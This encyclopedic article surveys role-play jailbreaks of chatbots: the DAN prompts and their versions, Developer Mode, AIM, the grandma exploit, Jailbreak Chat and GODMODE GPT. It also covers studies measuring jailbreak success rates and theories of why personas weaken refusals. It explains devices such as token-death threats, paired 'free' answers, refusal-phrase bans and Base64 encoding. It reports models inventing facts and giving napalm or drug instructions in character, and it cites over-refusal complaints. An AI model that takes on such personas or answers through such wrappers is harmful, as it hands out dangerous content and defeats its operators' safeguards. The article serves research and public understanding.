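# Role-play and persona jailbreaks: DAN, Developer Mode and the grandma exploit

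## The prompts and the people who wrote them

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A role-play jailbreak does this by giving the model a character to play or a story to tell. The best-known examples date from the first months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022. They include DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), Developer Mode, and the "grandma exploit", in which the model plays a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story. Hobbyists wrote most of them and shared them on Reddit and other public sites.

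Developers train a chatbot of this kind in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. It can then continue almost any sort of writing, including hate speech and crime fiction. Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with good replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. Safety training teaches it to refuse certain requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Safety training changes how the model responds, but much of what it learned in pretraining remains.

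The company that runs a chatbot usually also adds a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's messages and is normally hidden from users. In February 2023 Kevin Liu, a start-up founder, got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to print its system prompt, which included a rule to keep the rules confidential. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) classed Liu's trick as prompt injection, in which an outsider gives instructions meant to override the operator's. A jailbreak is meant to get past a chatbot's refusals, wherever they come from. The press often uses the two terms interchangeably, and some tricks are both.

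A persona is the character a model speaks as, either the polite assistant its developer trained or one that a prompt assigns. A wrapper is the role-play text that a user places around a request. The same wrapper can go around a request for a dirty joke or a question about explosives, which is why one student's prompt could spread to thousands of people who wanted different things from it.

### DAN and its versions

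The student was Walker, aged 22, who posted as u/walkerspider and gave reporters only his first name. According to The Washington Post, he had been reading a Reddit forum where people got ChatGPT to play roles such as a computer terminal and a catty teenage girl with opinions on Israel and the Palestinians. Others there were building deliberately evil versions of the chatbot. Walker told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that he wanted a neutral one and that the prompt took about an hour and a half of testing.

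The DAN prompt named the character, declared it free of the rules that bind an AI, listed some of its powers, told the model never to say it could not do something, and supplied a stock reminder for when the model dropped the role. It also told the model to answer each question twice, once as ordinary ChatGPT and once as DAN. The powers were tame, such as telling the time, pretending to browse the internet and presenting unverified information. These instructions openly called for invention, and the answers were largely invented. DAN told users that the CIA killed President Kennedy and predicted to the minute when machines would outgrow human control.

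Sources disagree about who wrote the first DAN prompt. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits another Reddit user, u/Seabout, with the first guide to making a DAN, on December 15, 2022. But the wording it attributes to Seabout is nearly the same as what the Post attributes to walkerspider, and both the Post and Getahun interviewed Walker as the originator. Seabout most likely wrote up a prompt that was already going around.

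Numbered successors followed within a day or so. Know Your Meme dates several early versions, Vice dates those from February 2023, and Tangermann mentions a version 7.0 in *Devious Hack Unlocks Deranged Alter Ego of ChatGPT*.

| Version | Date | Author | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | December 2022 | u/walkerspider (or u/Seabout) | The Washington Post; Know Your Meme |
| 2.0 | December 16, 2022 | u/AfSchool | Know Your Meme |
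| 2.5 | Undated | u/sinwarrior | Know Your Meme |
| 3.0 | January 9, 2023 | David Blunk | Getahun; Know Your Meme |
| 4.0 | Undated | Unknown | |
| 5.0 | February 4, 2023 | u/SessionGloomy | Vice; Know Your Meme |
| 6.0 | February 7, 2023 | An unnamed Reddit user | Vice |
| SAM ("Simple DAN") | February 7, 2023 | Unknown | Vice |
| 7.0 | About February 7, 2023 | Unknown | Tangermann |
| 8.0 to 11.0 | No reliable date | Unknown | |

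Later collections include DAN prompts numbered 8.0 to 11.0, but it is hard to tie any of them to a date or an author. Anybody could reword the text, add one to the last number and post the result, so "DAN 9.0" may well refer to different prompts in different places.

DAN 5.0 was the version that went viral. SessionGloomy turned the role into a game in which the model starts with 35 tokens, loses 4 each time it refuses, and "dies" when they run out, which would take nine refusals. (These tokens are points in the game, not the pieces of words that a model reads, which are also called tokens.) The threat was empty because a user cannot switch ChatGPT off. SessionGloomy wrote that the scheme seemed to scare DAN into submission, but Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Post that the model was only producing the words most likely to come next.

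Results varied widely between testers. CNBC got a violent haiku out of DAN, though Security Today's *See How Reddit Users Have Unlocked the Dark Side of ChatGPT* (2023) noted that the prompt worked only sporadically. Business Insider's *Reddit users have created a ChatGPT alter-ego* reported an answer on how to make crack cocaine. Vice asked for the worst word DAN knew and for a government secret, and ChatGPT declined both requests while still speaking as DAN. Under the Reddit post itself, complaints of failure outnumbered claims of success by about two to one, according to Pirate Wires' *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*. Pirate Wires' own attempt also failed. These anecdotes suggest that the screenshots people shared overstated how often the prompt worked, because few people bother to post a refusal.

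SessionGloomy soon added a note that OpenAI might have "nerfed" version 5.0, but admitted this was unconfirmed. Many users believed that the company was watching the forum and patching the prompts that became popular there. Garbage Day's *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT* called them "increasingly paranoid" about it. Their suspicion was reasonable, since OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told the Post in December that the company updated ChatGPT's model every week. But OpenAI declined to comment on DAN to either the Post or Vice, and a chatbot's replies differ from one try to the next even when nobody has changed anything, so users could not easily tell a patch from chance.

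The same author later wrote DAN Heavy, a longer prompt that also told the model to make up information it did not have. Pero reported in *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building* that when the model played a Russian hacker, the "malware" it produced was nonsense. SessionGloomy had already noticed in version 5.0 that DAN made more factual errors than plain ChatGPT and would argue that the Earth is purple if a user wanted it to.

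### The devices

DAN's simplest technique is to have the model play an AI chatbot with another name and without the rules. STAN ("Strive To Avoid Norms") and DUDE work the same way, as do the lesser-known PACO and "Based", which Vice came across. Some of these differ from DAN in little more than name. New names had a practical purpose, because by February 6, 2023, forum users were wondering whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to resist the word "DAN".

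A Developer Mode prompt uses a technical pretext instead of an alter ego. The user tells ChatGPT that it is running in an internal testing mode where the content rules do not apply. ChatGPT had no such mode at the time. The idea comes from ordinary software, where developers often have a hidden menu with the restrictions off. The two approaches are easy to combine, and *Jailbreak Attacks*, a catalogue of such prompts, includes a "DAN Mode" that uses both.

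AIM, short for "Always Intelligent and Machiavellian", is a prompt that has the model play an amoral adviser in a story, where Niccolò Machiavelli is the adviser's creator. Like DAN, the character has no rules, but its job is also to give unscrupulous advice. The "evil confidant" prompt, also from early 2023, has the same design, and Vice described an even earlier one in which a superintelligent AI assists a villain.

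DAN and Developer Mode both use the paired answer, which is a format more than a character. The model must give its normal reply and, next to it, the "free" one. Digital Trends' *What is a DAN prompt for ChatGPT?* treats this as typical of this family of prompts. Part of the appeal for users was surely comic, since the prim answer set up the rude one. The section on role-play and refusals considers why such a format might also weaken a refusal.

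Many prompts don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Pero found one that used a Jedi mind trick and another that involved diagnosing the chatbot with an invented psychological condition.

### The grandma exploit

The grandma exploit relies on sentiment rather than defiance. It became famous in April 2023 through Clyde, a chatbot that the messaging service Discord built on OpenAI's technology. A user asked Clyde to play a late grandmother who had worked in a napalm factory and used to talk about the work at bedtime. Clyde answered in character, with endearments, and named ingredients. Gizmodo reported the exchange but left out the ingredients and did not mention any check of their accuracy. Copies with other fictional frames, such as a film script or a cartoon episode, had appeared by April 19. At least two of them were refused before their writers found wording that worked.

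An entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, classifies the Clyde case as harm that has already happened because the chatbot gave out dangerous knowledge (OECD's *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'*). That is a generous standard, since the entry doesn't identify anyone who used or tested the instructions. A language model wrote the entry's summary.

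In June 2023 a Twitter user named Sid got ChatGPT, playing a grandmother, to read out product keys for Windows 10 Pro. The keys were real but nearly worthless. Hill explained in *ChatGPT, Google Bard Shares Generic Windows 11, Windows 10 Pro Keys* that they were generic keys, published on Microsoft's own website, which let a person install Windows but not activate it. In a test reported in HotHardware's *Here's How To Use ChatGPT To Generate Functional Windows 11 Install Keys*, the grandmother story worked on the older GPT-3.5 but not on the newer GPT-4.

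The Bing Chat case of October 2023 is different because the output was plainly usable. A CAPTCHA is a picture of distorted characters that websites use to tell people from bots, and Microsoft's chatbot had a filter against reading them. Denis Shiryaev uploaded one, and Bing Chat refused to read it. He then put the same characters into a picture of a locket, with a story about a grandmother who had just died, and Bing Chat transcribed them and added condolences. Neowin's *A fake dead grandmother's locket was used to break Bing Chat's CAPTCHA* (2023) reproduced the exchange. Unlike the napalm recipe, the answer was easy for anyone to check, by comparing it with the picture. But Shiryaev had changed the image as well as the words, so it isn't clear how much the grandmother story contributed. The filter might not have recognised a CAPTCHA inside a locket.

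The grandma exploit resurfaced in the summer of 2025. ITC.ua's *ChatGPT fell for the dead grandma trick* reported that a Reddit user had got GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chatbot model, to give out Windows 7 activation keys in the form of a lullaby. According to Windows Central's *ChatGPT falls for another Windows license key scam*, several users said the keys were useless.

A second Windows story broke a week later, in July. Marco Figueroa, who works on a bug bounty programme for AI systems (a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws), described how a guessing game, rather than a grandmother role-play, had led ChatGPT to reveal Windows 10 keys. Futurism's *Guess My Activation Key* traces the trick to an earlier, unnamed researcher. The keys were valid but had already appeared on public forums. One belonged to the bank Wells Fargo, which is more serious than a free copy of Windows because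 it suggests that a model can repeat private data that somebody posted by mistake, however the prompt is framed.

### Jailbreak Chat

By early 2023 the prompts were scattered across Reddit threads and Discord servers. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, collected them on a website called Jailbreak Chat. Visitors could try the prompts, add their own and vote them up or down based on how well they worked. Albert also wrote some himself and started a newsletter that had several thousand followers by April, according to Metz (2023) in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*. The site also had readers outside the English-speaking world, including the Spanish blogger Alvy (2023), who wrote about it that same month in *Una recopilación de jailbreaks para ChatGPT con triquiñuelas de todo tipo*.

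The votes were the closest thing the scene had to a measure of how well prompts worked, but they were a poor measure. Voters asked different questions on different days and didn't share a definition of success. A prompt could also keep a high score after it stopped working reliably. Metz found that the evil confidant prompt, which had got lockpicking instructions out of the original ChatGPT, worked only occasionally on GPT-4.

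OpenAI was fairly relaxed about jailbreaks at this point. A spokesperson told Metz that the company encourages people to push the limits of its models, though it warns, suspends or bans users who keep asking for forbidden content. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that the company was considering a bounty programme. Albert later took a job at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Jailbreak Chat has since gone offline, and there seems to be no good public record of when or why.

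### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known jailbreaker of the following years, who uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator (or "the Prompter"), became known for jailbreaking new models quickly. OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on May 13, 2024. By 2:29 that afternoon, Pliny had posted a prompt that got around its refusals, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*.

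Sixteen days later, Pliny released GODMODE GPT, a custom GPT with the jailbreak built into its instructions. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with standing instructions and shares through OpenAI's site. Anyone with the link could use the jailbroken chatbot without having to find a current prompt and paste it in, as DAN users did. Pliny's screenshots showed it explaining how to make methamphetamine and napalm. It lasted a few hours before OpenAI took it down. In a statement quoted by BGR, the company said it had "taken action due to a violation of our policies".

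Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024) does not establish how the built-in prompt worked, so it is unclear how much the prompt relied on role-play. The name "Godmode" and the talk of a "liberated" ChatGPT are in the DAN tradition. The public evidence for the drug and weapon recipes consists of screenshots, and BGR's writer thought a person could probably find such information online anyway, only more slowly.

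Pliny calls himself a white-hat hacker and a red teamer, someone who attacks a system to expose its weak points. In 2025 *Time* magazine included him, under his pseudonym, on its list of the hundred most influential people in AI. By contrast, the people who wrote jailbreaks in the Reddit threads of 2022 were mostly students doing it in their spare time.

### Reasons, and the case against publishing

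Most of the early authors said they wrote jailbreaks because it was fun. Albert compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game. SessionGloomy wanted to see how popular the post would become compared with those of other DAN makers. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society placed jailbreakers in a tradition that goes back to the phone hackers of the 1950s.

Some prompt writers also complained, with some justification, that ChatGPT was too restricted. Walker thought its restrictions blocked content they should have allowed, a fault researchers call over-refusal. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, needed a jailbreak to get a prediction for a college basketball tournament. Blunk, who wrote DAN 3.0, agreed with OpenAI that a company should take responsibility for its model but found this one "too restrictive", while SessionGloomy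 spoke of "needless, over-the-top censorship". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly agreed. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that people jailbreak because OpenAI has not worked out how to give them enough control, and that the need will shrink as it does.

Others had larger aims, as in Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They're Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia*. The person who wrote DAN 6.0 told Vice that the prompt exposed political biases that OpenAI had built into the chatbot. This argument is weak because a model without its safety training isn't neutral. It falls back on whatever its training text contained, and Vice cited an exchange in which ChatGPT approved of torturing people from certain countries. The prompt also slants the answers by asking the model to play a rebel, so the resulting opinions are no more the model's hidden views than its polite ones are.

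The most serious defence is that publishing prompts makes the systems safer. Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs a public database of AI incidents, told Getahun that users were in effect helping OpenAI build its guardrails. Brockman similarly called "democratized red teaming" one of the reasons for releasing the models. But a public post reaches everybody at once, and people are already copying the prompt while the company works on a fix. Pero cites the security firm Check Point, which had found would-be criminals getting past OpenAI's moderation to produce phishing messages and malware. Even SessionGloomy told Getahun of an unfinished prompt so "extreme" that it might be better not to release it.

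How much this matters depends on what a jailbreak gives a person. In 2023 that was often very little. In PC Gamer's *It's surprisingly easy to trick an AI chatbot*, a reporter got ChatGPT to talk about making illegal drugs but learned nothing that a quick web search would not have turned up. This is less reassuring as models improve. SessionGloomy also said that the real risk would come with a jailbroken GPT-5 or a later model.

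Security researchers have long handled the same dilemma by telling the company first and the public later. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, has handled at least one ChatGPT jailbreak this way. It warned that a determined attacker could use such a flaw to mass-produce phishing emails and malware, and reported that OpenAI had already mitigated the problem. The Reddit authors of 2022 and 2023 had no such routine to follow, and Brockman said OpenAI was still "considering" a bounty programme for their kind of work. S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for responsible AI at Penn State University, puts the main duty on the company in any case. Sundar compares AI to a public highway, where there will always be speeders and nobody excuses the authorities just because they put up a speed limit sign.

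## How often the prompts worked

In the spring of 2023 researchers began to measure how often jailbreak prompts worked, which could not be determined from screenshots or the votes on Jailbreak Chat. They combined many prompts with many forbidden questions and recorded the answers. Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model answers the forbidden question. This rate means little without the baseline rate, the share of the same questions that the model answers with no jailbreak.

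Most of the models tested in these studies date from 2023, and developers have since replaced them. The results show how well the early prompts worked against early defences, but they are a poor guide to how a current chatbot would respond.

### The first count

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) tested 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat. The researchers wrote 40 questions, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI prohibited, and tried every question in every prompt five times on GPT-3.5 and five times on GPT-4. The 31,200 queries cost about $400, and the researchers judged the answers by hand.

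They also sorted the prompts into ten patterns of three types:

- **Pretending** changes the setting but still asks the question. The model plays a character, takes on some responsibility or joins a supposed experiment.
- **Attention shifting** turns the question into a different task, such as continuing a text, translating, solving a logic problem or predicting what a program will print.
- **Privilege escalation** tells the model that its limits are off. The patterns here are an imagined superior model, a simulated jailbreak and a "sudo" mode, named after the command that gives a computer user an administrator's powers.

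A prompt can belong to more than one type. Pretending appeared in 76 of the 78 prompts, privilege escalation in 14 and attention shifting in 5. The types are not clearly separated, since Liu and colleagues put story continuation under attention shifting, although a story is as much a role-play device as a character is.

With the jailbreak prompts, GPT-3.5 gave a prohibited answer in 87.2% of attempts and GPT-4 in 74.6%. (One sentence in the paper gives 87.2% as GPT-4's rate, but this doesn't match the tables.) GPT-4's baseline rate, without the prompts, was 29.0%. Nearly all of that came from two subjects, political campaigning and government decisions, where GPT-4 never refused. Excluding those two, its baseline falls to about 5% and its rate with the prompts to about 66%, so the prompts made more difference in the remaining subjects than they did overall.

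The ranking of the patterns is weaker evidence because the top one, simulated jailbreaks, consisted of only two prompts, while 70 of the 78 prompts involved a character. Simulated jailbreaks worked 93.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for playing a character and 69.0% for program tasks.

Liu and colleagues also compared four versions of DAN. Version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, 7.0 in 196, 8.6 in 197 and 9.0 in all 200. They think OpenAI had learned to block the older wording, which is plausible for 5.0, the version that had gone viral. They date DAN 5.0 to February 25, 2023, and DAN 9.0 to March 6, but these are probably the dates the prompts reached Jailbreak Chat, since 5.0 had appeared on Reddit three weeks earlier.

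### JailbreakHub

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of prompts by ordinary users. The researchers used a system called JailbreakHub to gather 15,140 prompts of all kinds, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. Relying mainly on users' own tags, they identified 1,405 jailbreaks from 803 accounts.

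Of the 803 accounts, 632 shared only one jailbreak each. Only 28 shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most active, on Discord, posted 36 prompts over 250 days. From September 2023, about three quarters of new jailbreaks appeared on websites such as FlowGPT instead of Reddit or Discord. The prompts also grew longer, to an average of 555 tokens (pieces of words), about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts. The extra length may not have helped, as the researchers found no significant link between length and success.

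To find families of prompts, Shen and colleagues compared every pair by Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They linked the pairs that were similar enough and ran an algorithm to find tightly connected clusters. This produced 131 groups of prompts, which they called "communities". About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts.

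The eleven larger groups include "Basic", which contains the original DAN and its close copies; "Advanced", which combines Developer Mode with other devices; "Toxic", which tells the model to swear; and "Opposite", which adds a second character who contradicts the normal reply. The method compares wording, so it can separate prompts that share an idea. "DAN" is among the most distinctive words in several groups.

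For the test, the researchers took five prompts from each of the eleven groups: the earliest, the latest, the most central and two at random. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions for each of 13 scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. Each question went into each prompt five times:

13 scenarios × 30 questions × 5 repeats × 11 communities × 5 prompts = 107,250 samples

The test put 390 different questions to each of six models, many times over. This produced too many answers to check by hand, so ChatGLM, one of the six models, judged whether each answer, including its own, answered the question. Its judgments agreed with human labels on 89.8% of a sample of 400.

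### What the baseline changes

The results for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 show why a success rate needs a baseline. This table gives the results for five of the 13 scenarios and the average for all 13, as shares of attempts.

| Scenario | No jailbreak | Average prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.007 | 0.632 | 1.000 |
| Illegal activity | 0.053 | 0.517 | 1.000 |
| Health consultation | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.993 |
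| Financial advice | 0.800 | 0.746 | 1.000 |
| Political lobbying | 0.967 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| All 13 scenarios | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 |

GPT-3.5 answered about 5 out of 100 questions about illegal activity when asked directly and about 52 with an average jailbreak prompt. Across all scenarios, the jailbreaks raised the rate from 41.0% to 68.5%, a gain of 27.5 percentage points. The 68.5% therefore includes many answers that GPT-3.5 would have given anyway.

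For political lobbying, the average jailbreak prompt made GPT-3.5 less likely to comply. The model already wrote campaign material for almost anyone who asked, and some of the prompts led it to refuse. One prompt set up a sexual role-play, and the character declined to write campaign emails because that was not its purpose.

The overall average gives each scenario the same weight, so a question about retirement savings counts as much as one about poison. OpenAI restricted both, but few people would call the first dangerous. The prompts made the most difference on plainly harmful questions that the model had been refusing.

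The prompts were written for ChatGPT, and their effect on other models varied. They raised the attack success rate on GPT-4 from 0.442 to 0.685, an increase similar to that for GPT-3.5. The rate for Google's PaLM 2 rose only from 0.528 to 0.555. For Dolly, an open model from Databricks, it rose from 0.857 to 0.870, because Dolly refused few requests even without the prompts.

### The best prompts and the rest

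According to the paper's abstract, the five best of the 55 prompts reached a success rate of 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of them had been online for more than 240 days. The average across all 55 was 0.685.

On GPT-3.5, 37 of the 55 prompts scored above 0.80 and 15 above 0.95, so a minority of poor prompts pulled the average down. But all 55 came from the groups that people had copied most, presumably in part because they worked. Among 129 prompts sampled from the smaller groups, the average was 0.644, and only 39% scored above 0.80. A person who picked a jailbreak at random in early 2023 had a fair chance of getting an answer, but the chance was well below 95%.

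### The November 2023 model

Shen and colleagues ran the same prompts on later versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 0.671 on the June 2023 version and 0.103 on the November version. Even the best prompt's success rate fell from 0.997 to 0.477.

The baseline success rate, for questions asked directly, hardly changed between June (0.413) and November (0.416), so OpenAI had apparently not made the model stricter about the questions themselves. With the November model, a person was about four times as likely to get an answer by asking directly as by using an average jailbreak. When the researchers put harmless sums such as 1 + 1 inside the failed prompts, the model refused those too, which suggests that it was reacting to the jailbreak text around the question. The researchers suspect that OpenAI added a safeguard without announcing it.

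Rewording a prompt can get it past a defence that recognises old wording. When the researchers reworded the prompts automatically, the average rose to between 0.269 and 0.388, depending on the technique, and the best reworded prompt reached 0.857. This restored only part of the earlier success, and the average stayed below the baseline. Three prompts from the smaller groups scored above 0.80 without rewording, perhaps because they were too obscure for OpenAI to have noticed them.

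This kind of defence is also difficult because most jailbreaks closely resemble ordinary requests for games and stories. A filter that reacts to role-play in general would block both. The study did not measure whether the November model refused more innocent role-play than its predecessors.

### Three early filters

The study also tested three external filters on the March version of GPT-3.5, where the average success rate was 0.685 without them. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which checks the model's answer, lowered the rate by 0.091. A filter from the OpenChatKit project, which checks both the question and the answer, lowered it by 0.030, and Nvidia's NeMo-Guardrails, which checks the question before it reaches the model, lowered it by 0.019. Developers have since built much stronger filters.

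OpenAI's filter did far better against the most effective prompt, with a reduction of 0.431. Two of its largest reductions were for health questions (0.833) and legal questions (0.707), even though its categories cover things like violence, sex, hate and harassment. It was probably detecting the character's foul language more than the advice. If so, it would have missed the same advice from a politer character.

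### Machine-assisted studies

Three other groups used language models to produce, extend or vary the prompts.

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to invent characters who would comply with harmful requests and to write the prompts that assigned those roles. They collected 1,935 answers from each of three models across 43 categories of harm. With these prompts, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.23% to 42.48% for GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% for Anthropic's Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.92% for Vicuna, an open model. These figures come from the paper's table because one sentence in its text has the Claude 2 and Vicuna figures swapped.

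*DeepInception* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tests nested fiction, in which characters in a story create further stories. GPT-4 graded each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the paper reports the average as a percentage of 5. A refusal gets a 1, so a model that refuses everything scores 20%. GPT-4 itself scored 41.6%, which is an average grade of about 2, not success in four attempts out of ten. On a second set of requests, every model tested, including the newer Llama 3 models, scored below 23%, close to the 20% for complete refusal. A version in which another model asked follow-up questions scored between 30.9% and 69.9%.

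*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested 77 human-written templates on 100 questions. On ChatGPT, the best template worked for 99 of the questions, but on average only 22.38 of the 77 templates (29%) worked for a given question. Meta's Llama 2, which had more thorough safety training, was much more resistant. Its best template worked for 20 questions, and on average fewer than one template worked for a given question. The researchers then used a language model to vary the templates, and the best resulting template worked for 60 questions on Llama 2. A model that resisted the prompts in circulation could evidently still be vulnerable to variations on them.

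### Why the rates cannot be ranked

All five studies tested GPT-4, so it is tempting to line up their results.

| Study | Figure for GPT-4 | What the figure measures | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 74.6% | Attempts that got a prohibited answer, across 78 prompts | People |
| Shen and colleagues | 68.5% | Attempts that got an answer, across 55 prompts | ChatGLM |
| Yu and colleagues | Over 60% | Questions that at least one of five selected templates got answered | A small model trained for the task |
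| Shah and colleagues | 42.48% | Answers with harmful content | GPT-4 |
| Li and colleagues | 41.6% | Average harm grade, where refusal is 20% | GPT-4 |

The order is almost useless for judging which prompts were stronger. Yu and colleagues allowed five tries per question and chose templates that had done well in earlier tests, while Liu and colleagues averaged over good and bad prompts. The researchers also tested different versions of GPT-4, and the November 2023 result for GPT-3.5 shows how much results can differ between versions.

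The questions differed even more. Shah and colleagues often used mild questions because GPT-4 would not write explicit ones. For disinformation, they asked how someone might spread their perspective widely. An ordinary chatbot answers that harmlessly, so the baseline of 0.23% doesn't show that GPT-4 was refusing. That baseline is 2 harmful answers out of 860, so one or two more or fewer would greatly change the 185-fold increase the paper claims. Many of the harmful answers were bigoted or conspiratorial opinions rather than instructions for a crime.

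Shah and colleagues checked their grader against 300 answers they had labelled by hand. When it called an answer harmful, it was right 91% of the time, but it missed about a third of the harmful answers, so they reasonably describe their rates as a lower bound. If the grader's error rates were the same across all the answers, the true figure for GPT-4 would be closer to 59% than to the measured 42%.

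None of the five studies systematically checked whether the answers were correct. Shen and colleagues required an answer to address the question, which ruled out vague replies but not confident, false ones, so the answers DAN often made up would have counted as successes.

The choice of grader can greatly change the measured success rate. Yu and colleagues ran several graders on the same 1,540 ChatGPT answers, which they had also labelled by hand. The graders' error rates imply that about 35% of the answers were real jailbreaks. The measured rate would have been about 38% with GPT-4 as the grader, about 18% with a search for stock refusal phrases, and about 7% with OpenAI's moderation filter. That spread is nearly as wide as the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

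## Why playing a role can weaken refusals

A role-play prompt usually states the harmful request openly, yet a model that refuses the same request when asked directly may answer it inside a story. One explanation is that the goals of the model's training conflict, and the role-play shifts the balance toward answering. Another is that the polite assistant is only one of many characters the model can play. In 2026, researchers tested parts of both explanations by measuring activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes text.

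### Conflicting goals and gaps in training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two ways safety training fails. In the first, called competing objectives, a jailbreak sets safety training against instruction tuning and pretraining, so that a refusal would disobey an instruction or be an unlikely continuation of the text.

On this account, DAN exploits both instruction tuning and pretraining. It gives the model many instructions about the character, and instruction tuning makes the model more likely to follow them. It also has the reply start with the character's name. In ordinary text, a rebellious character rarely gives a polite refusal, so pretraining makes an answer more likely.

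The paired answer may work in a similar way. Even if the model refuses in its first reply, the format requires a different second one, and another refusal would break the pattern. This is only an inference, since Wei and colleagues did not test the format by itself, but they did test two related devices on GPT-4. An instruction to open with an eager phrase produced harmful answers to 22% of requests, compared with 6% when the phrase was a plain greeting. Rules against the usual wording of a refusal produced harmful answers to 25% of requests, while reversing those rules produced none.

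The second failure, mismatched generalization, happens because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests it was given in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. It had learned to read Base64, but its safety training probably included few harmful requests in that form. Elaborate fiction might get past safety training for the same reason if that training consisted mostly of blunt requests.

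For their main test, Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing and labelled the models' answers by hand. They included four prompts from Jailbreak Chat that they considered similar in spirit to DAN, but they did not test DAN itself.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 3% | 0% |
| AIM | 75% | 0% |
| Developer Mode | 53% | 0% |
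| Developer Mode, a variant | 50% | 9% |
| Evil confidant | 0% | 0% |
| Evil confidant, as a system prompt | 53% | Not tested |

AIM did about as well on a further 317 requests, succeeding on 86% with GPT-4 and again on none with Claude. According to the paper's text, all the role-play prompts failed on Claude, but in its results the Developer Mode variant succeeded on 9%, or three requests. The evil confidant prompt never worked on GPT-4 as a user message but worked about half the time as a system prompt, so a prompt's effect can depend heavily on where it is placed.

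Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. If so, the training worked but was crude, because Claude also refused a harmless control request inside the role-play prompts. This suggests that it was reacting to the role-play prompts themselves, much as GPT-3.5 did from November 2023. The training also did little outside role-play. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks in the study got an answer from Claude. This fits mismatched generalization well, since Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to resist one kind of attack but left it vulnerable to others.

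The competing-objectives explanation is harder to confirm without access to a model's internals or training data. Wei and colleagues had neither, and they describe their evidence as indirect. They argue that making models larger will not remove the conflict, because it is part of the training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, so even safety training trades safety off against staying close to the text that model would be likely to produce.

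### The model as a simulator

The other explanation starts from pretraining. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a model trained to predict text is a kind of simulator. Janus compared it to the laws of physics, which govern a person without sharing that person's aims. The prompt sets the starting conditions, and the model predicts how the text would continue. If the text is about a smuggler, the model writes a smuggler's plans. The model is separate from the characters it writes, and would just as readily write one with the opposite goals.

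Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) applied this idea to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, using the game of twenty questions as an example. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object does not pick one. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues think characters work the same way. The conversation leaves a range of possible characters open, and each new line narrows the range.

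On this view, the DAN prompt changed which character the model was writing, rather than persuading the assistant to misbehave. Shanahan and colleagues accept that a jailbreak shows what sort of characters the underlying model can produce, but they deny that the model has any "true authentic voice" to reveal, so DAN was not the real ChatGPT.

Both works are mainly about models that have had only pretraining, so they are a weaker guide to ChatGPT, which had a good deal of later training. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge this focus and call the effect of later training on their view "unclear".

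### The Waluigi effect

In March 2023 Cleo Nardo extended the simulator view to chatbots like ChatGPT with the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous double of Nintendo's Luigi. Nardo's central claim, restated in the forum post *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, is that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the model to show the exact opposite.

Nardo argued in part that rules and rule-breaking tend to appear in the same texts. In a novel that opens with a strict law, somebody will probably break it. Nardo also argued that specifying a character's traits is most of the work of creating it, and that reversing them afterwards takes little effort. Nardo's example was DAN, a near-perfect inversion of the character that OpenAI had trained.

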